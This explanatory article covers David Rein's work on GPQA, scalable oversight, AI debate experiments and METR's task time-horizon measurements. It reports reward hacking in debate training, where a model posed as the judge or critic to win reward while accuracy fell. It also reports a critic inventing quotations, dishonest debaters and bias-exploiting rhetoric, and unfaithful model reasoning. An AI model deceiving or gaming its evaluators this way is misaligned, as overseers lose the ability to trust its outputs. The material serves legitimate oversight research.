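# David Rein's work on scalable oversight, debate and measuring AI research ability

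## Who is David Rein, and what was his GPQA benchmark built to test?

David Rein is an AI safety researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. He is the first author of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AI companies quote GPQA scores when they release new language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. His early research, at New York University with Sam Bowman, asked how people can check answers they could not have found themselves. At METR he measures how much AI agents can do, above all in software and AI research. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and continue.

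Rein was also an early employee of Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models, and he listed it as a second affiliation on Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). He next went to METR, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano founded in 2022 as ARC Evals and which took its present form in December 2023. He wrote most of his papers with others. The bibliography dblp lists him first of eight authors on GPQA, third of seven on the debate paper (the first three share equal credit) and last of four on METR's 2025 trial of AI tools with software developers. According to *David Rein*, a profile page by TraeAI, he worked on safety testing inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in 2026.

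### Scalable oversight

Rein came to benchmarks through scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably check on their own. Suppose a biologist asks a language model which compound a four-step chemical synthesis produces. The model names a compound and explains each step fluently. She can follow the explanation, but she cannot tell whether the third step would work. A chemist could tell her, but if she has no chemist to ask, or if chemists find the question hard too, she can only go by how convincing the explanation sounds.

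The same weakness affects training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method, people rate or rank a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Nothing in this process measures truth directly. If a rater cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, she will favor whichever sounds better, and the model will learn to produce answers that sound good. Michael and colleagues conclude that RLHF will then train models merely to sound truthful. They did not test this experimentally, but they cite sycophancy, the habit of echoing a user's opinions, as an early documented form of the problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting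 a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein was asked when he had realized that existing evaluations fell short. He said scalable oversight was "a major motivation for GPQA" and had got him started on evaluations.

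Studying the problem requires questions with known answers, so that an experimenter can score the supervisor, but the answers must be hard to look up, or the supervisor would need no help. Researchers use a design called sandwiching, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, describe as testing oversight with a model that beats unassisted non-experts but not experts. The non-experts work with the model without access to the experts' knowledge, which is used to judge how well they did. A 2022 study led by Bowman tried this with general exam questions and with questions about long stories that the judges could not fully read. Hiding a story is an easy way to keep judges from knowing the answer, but it is artificial, and Recchia and colleagues doubt that success there carries over to problems that are hard because they need years of training.

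### Building GPQA

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Rein and his coauthors wanted questions that clever non-specialists couldn't answer even with a search engine, but whose answers specialists could still confirm.

People who held or were pursuing a PhD wrote the questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four answer options and an explanation of the right one. Other experts in the same field then tried each question and could raise doubts about it. Finally, skilled non-experts, who specialized in other fields, tried the questions with unrestricted access to the web. A physicist might get a chemistry question, for example. One physics question, shown on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results page, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let an observer tell the two levels apart. A search will turn up the relevant formula in seconds,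 but only for someone who already knows that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy.

The main set has 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect, and that the non-experts scored 34% after spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. Blind guessing among four options yields 25%.

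With half an hour and full web access, the non-experts scored nine percentage points above chance. Adjusting for guessing shows the gap between them and the experts more clearly. Suppose a person either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options. If *k* is the share of questions they know, their accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. By this measure, the non-experts knew 12% of the answers and the experts knew 53%, or 65% using the experts' corrected accuracy. The model is crude because real people can rule out an option or two, but it correctly suggests that the non-experts knew very little of this material and could not look it up.

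That makes the set usable for oversight research. An experimenter can have a non-expert supervise an advisor who knows more than she does and may mislead her. Alone, she would be right about a third of the time. The experimenter can use the answer key to measure how much a given method of oversight improves on that, and researchers have since run debates between AI systems on GPQA questions for this purpose. But the measurement depends on the key being correct, and it is a little worrying that specialists who had not written a question gave the official answer only 65% of the time. Some of their misses were slips, but others could mean that the question or its key was wrong.

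### Diamond and the launch tables

GPQA Diamond is a stricter subset made up of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and at most one of the three non-experts got right. When two experts independently reach the same answer as the question's writer, that answer is much less likely to be wrong.

This way of choosing questions complicates comparisons between models and humans in a way people often overlook. The 65% expert and 34% non-expert accuracies are for the full set of 448 questions. Diamond contains only questions that the original experts answered correctly and most of the original non-experts got wrong. A new group of experts would therefore score below 100%, and new non-experts would score somewhat higher than the first group. Claims that a model "beats PhDs" on Diamond usually compare its score with the 65% from the full set, so they are less precise than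 they sound.

Diamond suited AI companies because it is small, and so cheap to run, and a computer can grade it. Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, tells each model to reason step by step and end with a set phrase giving the letter of its answer, then searches the reply for that phrase. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a UK government library of AI tests, also runs the Diamond subset. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all listed GPQA at product launches, according to From the New World's critical commentary *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*.

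The commentary criticizes companies for presenting the score as a measure of reasoning, when the questions were chosen because generalists lack the narrow expertise to answer them. Vals AI ran several models both with and without reasoning before the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 79.55% to 85.86% when it reasoned first, and Grok 4 Fast from 62.12% to 85.35%, though a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 81.57% to 76.52%. Since a model's stored knowledge should be much the same in both settings, gains as large as the first two suggest that the questions test reasoning as well as recall. The complaint still holds for comparisons with people, because the non-experts lacked training in the subject, and outscoring them does not show that a model reasons better than they do.

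Scores on Diamond rose from near guessing to near the maximum in about three years:

| Model | Score on GPQA Diamond | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.56% | Vals AI |
| GPT-4, at GPQA's release in 2023 | 39% | Zollicoffer and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 50.25% | Vals AI |
| o1 | 73.23% | Vals AI |
| o3 | 84.09% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5 | 85.61% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 91.67% | Vals AI |
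| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | 95.45% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 96.0% | OpenAI |

The last figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement by the model's developer, OpenAI. Developers have an interest in reporting high scores, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares such claims with its own runs. OpenAI's table covers five other models that Vals AI also tested, and for each of them the two scores are within a percentage point of each other.

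### Saturation

In a late September 2025 interview about METR's work, on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, Rein said GPQA was "mostly saturated or pretty close to it". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Rein explained that models usually do badly on a new benchmark, then improve until it saturates, meaning that the top models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. The ceiling may be below 100% because some questions contain mistakes. Rein uses the term "noise ceiling" for the best score one could reasonably expect given those errors.

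He was slightly early. Grok 4's 88.13% was about the best score Vals AI had measured among models then available, but the record rose another seven points by February 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but described it as clearly saturated. Vals AI has since stopped running GPQA on new models.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.45% differ by a single question, and the best and worst of the six models in OpenAI's table are about seven questions apart. A score near 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of those differences could be luck.

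Rein puts little weight on error bars of this kind. He said in an interview transcript from The Transcript Desk that reporting them is good practice, but that they are almost always a tiny fraction of the actual uncertainty. The larger uncertainty is how well a score predicts performance on other tasks. On AXRP, he wondered how models could answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can do and still fail at errands not much harder than booking a flight. METR responded by measuring the length of the tasks a model can finish instead of grading by expertise.

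Others have tried to make larger tests of the old kind. *SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 questions in 285 disciplines, with nearly ten options each, and the best model at its release scored 61.82%. Epoch AI thinks new tests will have to give up at least one of three features of the old ones: the questions are text-only, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts can work them out in a few hours.

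### Flawed questions and leaked ones

Diamond's real ceiling depends on how many of its answer keys are wrong. Recchia and colleagues had 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, work through all 198 questions. They marked seven as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question's author. For several of these, one of the original GPQA checkers had also expressed doubt. If all seven keys are wrong, a perfect solver would match the key on 191 questions, or 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, which corresponds to 190 questions. This doesn't prove that Astra is one question short of the ceiling, because a disputed key may be right and a model can match a wrong one, but there is clearly not much left to gain.

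*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a statistical check for wrong answer keys, gives a milder picture. It borrows a method from exam design that models each answer as depending on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. When a key is wrong, strong models tend to choose the same other option. The audit ranked 19,164 benchmark entries by how suspect they looked, and six of the 165 from GPQA Diamond ranked above its cutoff. A random ordering would have put seven or eight there. The audit counts GPQA's keys as correct anyway, because only specialists could settle the matter, and it notes that a well-made wrong option produces the same pattern.

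Leakage is harder to assess. If the questions and answers get into the text on which companies train their models, a high score may reflect memory. The *Dataset Card for GPQA* on Hugging Face asks users not to reveal examples, and the access terms there mention training corpora. Worked examples are on the open web anyway, including on Vals AI's page. Two patterns in the scores count against wholesale memorization, though neither is decisive. A model that had memorized the answer key would gain little from reasoning first, but most of the models that Vals AI tested with and without reasoning gained a good deal. Such a model would also reproduce the key's mistakes and score close to 100%, but the best models have stopped a few points short. Partial leakage would be consistent with both patterns.

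Safety filters have recently begun to distort GPQA scores too, because companies now make some models refuse questions that touch on dangerous biology or chemistry. Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 93.18% using a fallback that passed refused questions to another Claude model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting the refusals as failures lowers the score to 55.56%, a loss of about 75 questions. Both figures are correct, but only the first is a good measure of what Anthropic's models know.

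### Oversight research after the models passed the experts

Sandwiching requires a model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts, but the best models now outperform the experts on GPQA. The benchmark can still be used to study oversight, because human non-experts find its questions as hard as they did in 2023, a model that scores 96% is the kind of superior advisor that oversight researchers worry about, and researchers can still check answers against the key.

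Such a model makes too few mistakes to test a supervisor well. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine of the 198 Diamond questions in Vals AI's run, so a supervisor who approved every answer without checking would be right 95% of the time. Elasky and colleagues, looking for tasks in 2026, found most available benchmarks either saturated or noisily labeled, and chose competitive programming and the visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The same Gemini model solved 62.5% of 120 puzzles, leaving 45 wrong answers for a judge to catch. However, a computer can check code and puzzles automatically, and these tasks don't reproduce the situation GPQA was made to capture, in which the judge lacks expertise.

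Another option is to supply the errors by hand. Recchia and colleagues turned the 191 questions they trusted into GPQA Diamond Plus, which pairs each correct solution with a deceptive one that argues for a wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and specialists tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web. Each deceptive solution is labeled with the number of the step where it first goes wrong, so experimenters can check whether a judge who rejects it has found the real flaw or just been lucky. They couldn't check this with an answer key alone. Because the drafts came from a 2023 system, it is an open question how well the planted errors represent the deceptions of a much stronger model.

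Some safety studies can use Diamond regardless of how well models score on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 models all 198 questions, along with 300 from an older general exam, to test whether their written reasoning is honest. In some trials, the prompt hinted at an answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer and then invents an unrelated justification, its stated reasoning is unfaithful whether or not the official answer key is right.

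All of this work still depends on someone having known the answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider tasks that span too many fields for any single expert to judge the result. Their experts only name an option they can rule out. Suppose a question has four options and the expert is equally likely to exclude any of the three wrong ones. A model's wrong answers will then match the excluded option one time in three, and its correct answers never will. So if a model picks the excluded option on 5% of questions, its error rate is about 15%. The experimenter can estimate this without knowing any of the correct answers, but the estimate depends on the assumption that experts exclude each wrong option equally often. If they rule out only the obviously bad options, the model will look better than it is.

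## Can a judge find the truth by listening to two experts argue?

A person who cannot check one advisor's answer may do better with two advisors who disagree. In what oversight researchers call debate, two informed debaters defend opposing answers before a less informed judge, who picks one. Rein worked on two debate experiments at New York University (NYU). The debaters were people in the 2023 experiment and language models in the 2024 follow-up.

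### The case for debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each agent has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's answer, so the judge doesn't have to find them herself. Over many debates, a model should learn to avoid claims that a copy of itself could refute. This depends on the premise, as Michael and colleagues put it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If confusing the judge works better than telling the truth, debate training will teach models to confuse judges.

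Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. Suppose they debate whether the first player can force a win in a board game. Nobody can check every line of play, but one debater can name a winning move, the other can name the best reply, and so on until the game ends in a position anyone can read. The judge examines only that line, and she can trust the result if both sides chose their strongest moves.

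Early tests with people were discouraging. In debates about physics puzzles in 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument whose mistake neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues at NYU ran one- and two-turn debates about short stories and found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. The judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and Michael and colleagues suspect the judges learned more from skimming than from the debaters. The debaters also faced at most one rebuttal, and the judges could not ask questions.

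### The 2023 experiment

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a story the judge could not read. The judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The stories were public-domain science fiction, averaging about 27,700 characters. The team took questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, choosing ones that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and every reader with unlimited time got right. Each debate was between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge is little help with invented plots, and in 91% of the debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% on each answer.

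Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge ended the session. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlighted real quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the text, but anything else a debater wrote might be false. One round could reveal about 1.8% of an average story.

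Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years of experience studying Jewish legal reasoning.

The team compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The consultant got twice a debater's character limits, so the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate. The researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF (training on human ratings).

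On every turn, the judge stated a probability for each answer. Her final score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability she gave the correct answer at the end and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. Suppose she stops after two extra rounds with 90% on the correct answer. She scores log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25. If she has put that 90% on the wrong answer, *p* is 0.1 and she scores about −3.42. Ending at once with 50% on each answer, the equivalent of flipping a coin, scores −1. Under this rule a judge does best on average by reporting what she really believes. The charge for continuing means that another round pays only if she expects to learn more than 0.05 bits from it, where one bit is enough to settle an even question. The scores fed a leaderboard and did not affect the judges' hourly pay.

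### What the judges got right and wrong

The team collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023, some of them with GPT-4 in the expert's role:

| Setting | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
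| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and they needed fewer rounds. The researchers estimated that judges could realistically reach about 92.5% accuracy at most, since some questions were arguable or had a wrong answer key. The p-value for the difference in accuracy is 0.04, which is weak evidence. If one more debate had ended with a wrong verdict, the same test would give about 0.06. The test also assumes that the sessions were independent, although many shared stories, questions and participants.

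Debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 was the expert. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much worse at answering its opponent.

The calibration column measures the average gap between how confident judges were in their final verdicts and how often they were right. Human debate did best here too, but judges in every setting were overconfident when they claimed 90% confidence or more. When they claimed at least 95% in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Confident mistakes like these are why the average scores look so poor. Someone who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% confidence would have averaged about −0.7, but only the human debates averaged better than −1, the score for a coin flip.

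Michael and colleagues then reviewed the wrong verdicts. Judging from the percentages, there were about 25 in each human setting. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. This did not happen in the debates, where an opponent could supply the evidence. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other. (A session could have several errors.) Requiring judges to wait one more round would prevent the hasty verdicts with fairly little extra effort.

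Some features of the experiment limit what one can conclude from it. The team introduced consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July. Judges learned the right answer after every session, so they may have had more practice by the time they met consultants, which would work against debate. The participants also changed over the months, which could have shifted the result either way. The experts had a text the judge lacked but were not better reasoners, so the experiment tested only a narrow kind of advantage. The dishonest debaters may also have missed lies that would have won. One can't tell from the transcripts, because someone would have to invent the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

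### Does debate improve as the debaters do?

For AI safety, how judges' accuracy changes with debaters' skill matters more than the 84%. If better debaters make judges more accurate, debate will keep working as AI systems improve. Michael and colleagues argue that it will. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. The error analysis seems to fit, because a more skilled honest debater should overlook less, and a more skilled dishonest consultant should be better at hiding evidence.

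This is weak evidence of a trend, because it compares only two kinds of expert and neither six-point change is statistically significant. GPT-4 also differed from the humans in more than skill. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, probably because its honesty training made it bad at arguing for false answers. Human consultants who had to lie fooled the judge 40% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that skill would help dishonest debaters too.

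In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the trend on the same kind of stories with many AI debaters. They made some debaters more persuasive by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Human judges were right 88% of the time with the most persuasive debaters, 78% with the most persuasive consultants and 60% with no help. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. The null result with GPT-4 in 2023 therefore seems to have been due more to that model and its prompts than to AI debate in general.

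The decline in consultancy may be partly due to the judge, though. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out that the AI judge in that experiment agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. They trained their own judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts to make it less agreeable and better calibrated.

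Their main contribution was to train the debaters as well. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and had it imitate transcripts of earlier debates, including those from the 2023 experiment. It then debated copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would end up in that side after each. Training made the better speech more likely, by an amount that depended on the difference. If *r* is the judge's expected confidence, the target probability of preferring speech 0 to speech 1 is

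*P* = σ(7*r*₀ − 7*r*₁),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one speech leads to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. The usual version of the method would record only that the first speech won. No step uses the correct answer.

On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with ones that had only imitated transcripts. Training consultants in the same way made no difference to accuracy, so the 2023 prediction held for debate on these stories but not for consultancy, which was expected to get worse. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with a different, untrained one (a correlation of 0.98). For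 consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned quirks of one judge.

### How much does rebuttal matter?

Arnesen and colleagues also tested which parts of debate help the judge. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. When the researchers ran separate consultancies for the two answers and averaged the judge's verdicts, accuracy was 72%. It rose to 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches side by side, and to 77% with full debate. That last step adds only the ability of each side to see and answer the other, and it accounts for two points of the nine-point gain over a single consultant. One-turn debates, in which neither side can answer the other, did as well as two-turn debates.

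This fits poorly with the original argument, which expects debate to help mainly by exposing the other side's lies. On these stories, most of the benefit comes from hearing the evidence for both answers. Other results are consistent with this. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that a single independent critique produced nearly all of the gain, and that further rebuttals neither helped nor hurt.

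### When nobody has a hidden text

Debate can easily look good when the judge can't see the story, because each debater can give her evidence she would otherwise lack. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used nine tasks, only three of which had a hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. The study used GPQA in two forms. In one, the debaters and judge saw the same question and two answer options. In the other, the debaters could also read and quote the expert's written explanation.

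Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task. But a judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat, because half of the consultants argue for a falsehood. Debate beat that baseline on tasks with a hidden text for all but the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On the text-only tasks without one, which included plain GPQA, GPT-3.5 improved significantly with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not, and Gemma 7B did better alone. The study's main results pool GPQA with other tasks of the same kind, so they don't show how much debate helped on GPQA.

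The researchers read 12 failed debates on logic puzzles and traced 11 to the judge's faulty logic. The honest debater had often identified the flaw, but the judge failed to make use of it.

Debate looked better when the model could choose its side, as it would in practice. Consultants who could choose picked the right answer most of the time, but when they picked the wrong one, the judge usually accepted it. Judges caught many more of these errors when an opponent argued against the model, though they also rejected more correct answers.

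Elasky and colleagues have a plausible account of when a critic helps. They tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles, where the judge could see the whole task. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings. In those, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

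Very weak judges may do better when the experts cooperate than when they argue. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of models, the protocol beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did around 3% worse than debate for stronger ones.

### Judges with opinions, and debaters with tricks

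The judges in the 2023 study had no prior views about the plots of the obscure science fiction stories they were asked about. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead asked about real but unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life. It recruited 507 people across five experiments, with groups arranged so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged. Debate can therefore correct people's mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Combining several judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. AI judges showed no consistent pattern. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%,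 while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

Debate is also vulnerable to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most versions, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to trust longer or more technical-sounding text. On average this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right. The effect would probably be smaller in a live debate, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge and left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the manipulation.

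### Debate as a training method

Most of these experiments measure whether a judge picks the right answer, but Irving and colleagues wanted debate to make the models honest. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) set out four conditions that would have to hold for developers to rely on debate for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent must have become good at debate, being good at debate must imply being mostly honest, the agent must stay that honest once it is in use, and the setting must tolerate some errors. Judge accuracy provides only indirect evidence, mainly about the second condition.

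The most direct evidence on training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style math problems, using only the verdicts of a weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that attacked each solution. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

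Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included passages posing as the judge or the critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic, and a model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the gain in peak accuracy, because on tasks without an answer key developers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

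Rebuttal also helped here when the judge was weak enough. After the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge.

The researchers got these results only after limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. They capped critiques at 150 words, which stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without a limit like this, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge.

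## How does METR measure the length of task an AI can complete?

Benchmarks like GPQA saturate within a few years, so they can't be used to compare a 2019 model with a 2026 one, and a score on one benchmark doesn't convert into a score on the next. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed using human working time as a single scale. They rate each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which they predict it will succeed half the time.

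Rein is one of the paper's 26 authors. He is also the lead author of HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), the collection that supplies nearly all the tasks longer than a minute.

### Timing people

HCAST consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can grade. The 2025 paper used 97 of them, rated at between one minute and 30 hours. One of the one-minute tasks is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data files from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, by writing code for graphics chips, while keeping all its features working.

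To measure models from before 2023, METR added 66 very short tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds. It also added seven eight-hour machine learning tasks from RE-Bench, another METR collection.

METR hired professionals from the relevant fields to attempt the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and were asked to work as fast as they could. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog summary, adds that METR paid extra for speed or success, and that people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours.

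On HCAST and RE-Bench, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. METR calculates a task's length from the successful attempts only, because a failed attempt doesn't show how long the task takes. But excluding failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to run out of time.

METR combines the times from successful attempts using the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together. If three people take one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 3.3, because the geometric mean gives the slow person less influence. This suits the data because people's times differ by ratios more than by fixed amounts. The next step also uses the logarithm of task length, and the geometric mean is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale.

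These people started each task with little background. In a side experiment by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code to work through real issues from it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire two hours, and someone who knows the project might finish it much faster.

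### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR runs each model on each task several times, typically six or eight, and marks every run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, a run passes when it reaches a threshold set at human performance. Reviewers also check for runs that earned a pass by exploiting the grading program.

METR then fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of human length *t*:

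*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The steepness *b* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

For GPT-5, METR estimated a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and about 25 minutes at 80%. For an 80% chance of success, (*t*/*h*)^*b* must equal 0.25, so *b* = ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81. On an eight-hour task, (480/137)^0.81 is about 2.8, so the predicted chance of success is 1/3.8, or roughly 26%. GPT-5 should therefore complete some tasks that take a person a full working day, but fail about one in five that take 25 minutes.

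On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon is about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long a model can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

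A task also counts as long only if people can't easily divide the work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The figure applies to self-contained technical tasks that can be graded automatically. METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons are far shorter for research inside AI companies.

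### The trend

Time horizons have grown from seconds to days in seven years. The table combines estimates from several versions of METR's task set, so small differences mean little. The GPT-4 figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information.

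| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
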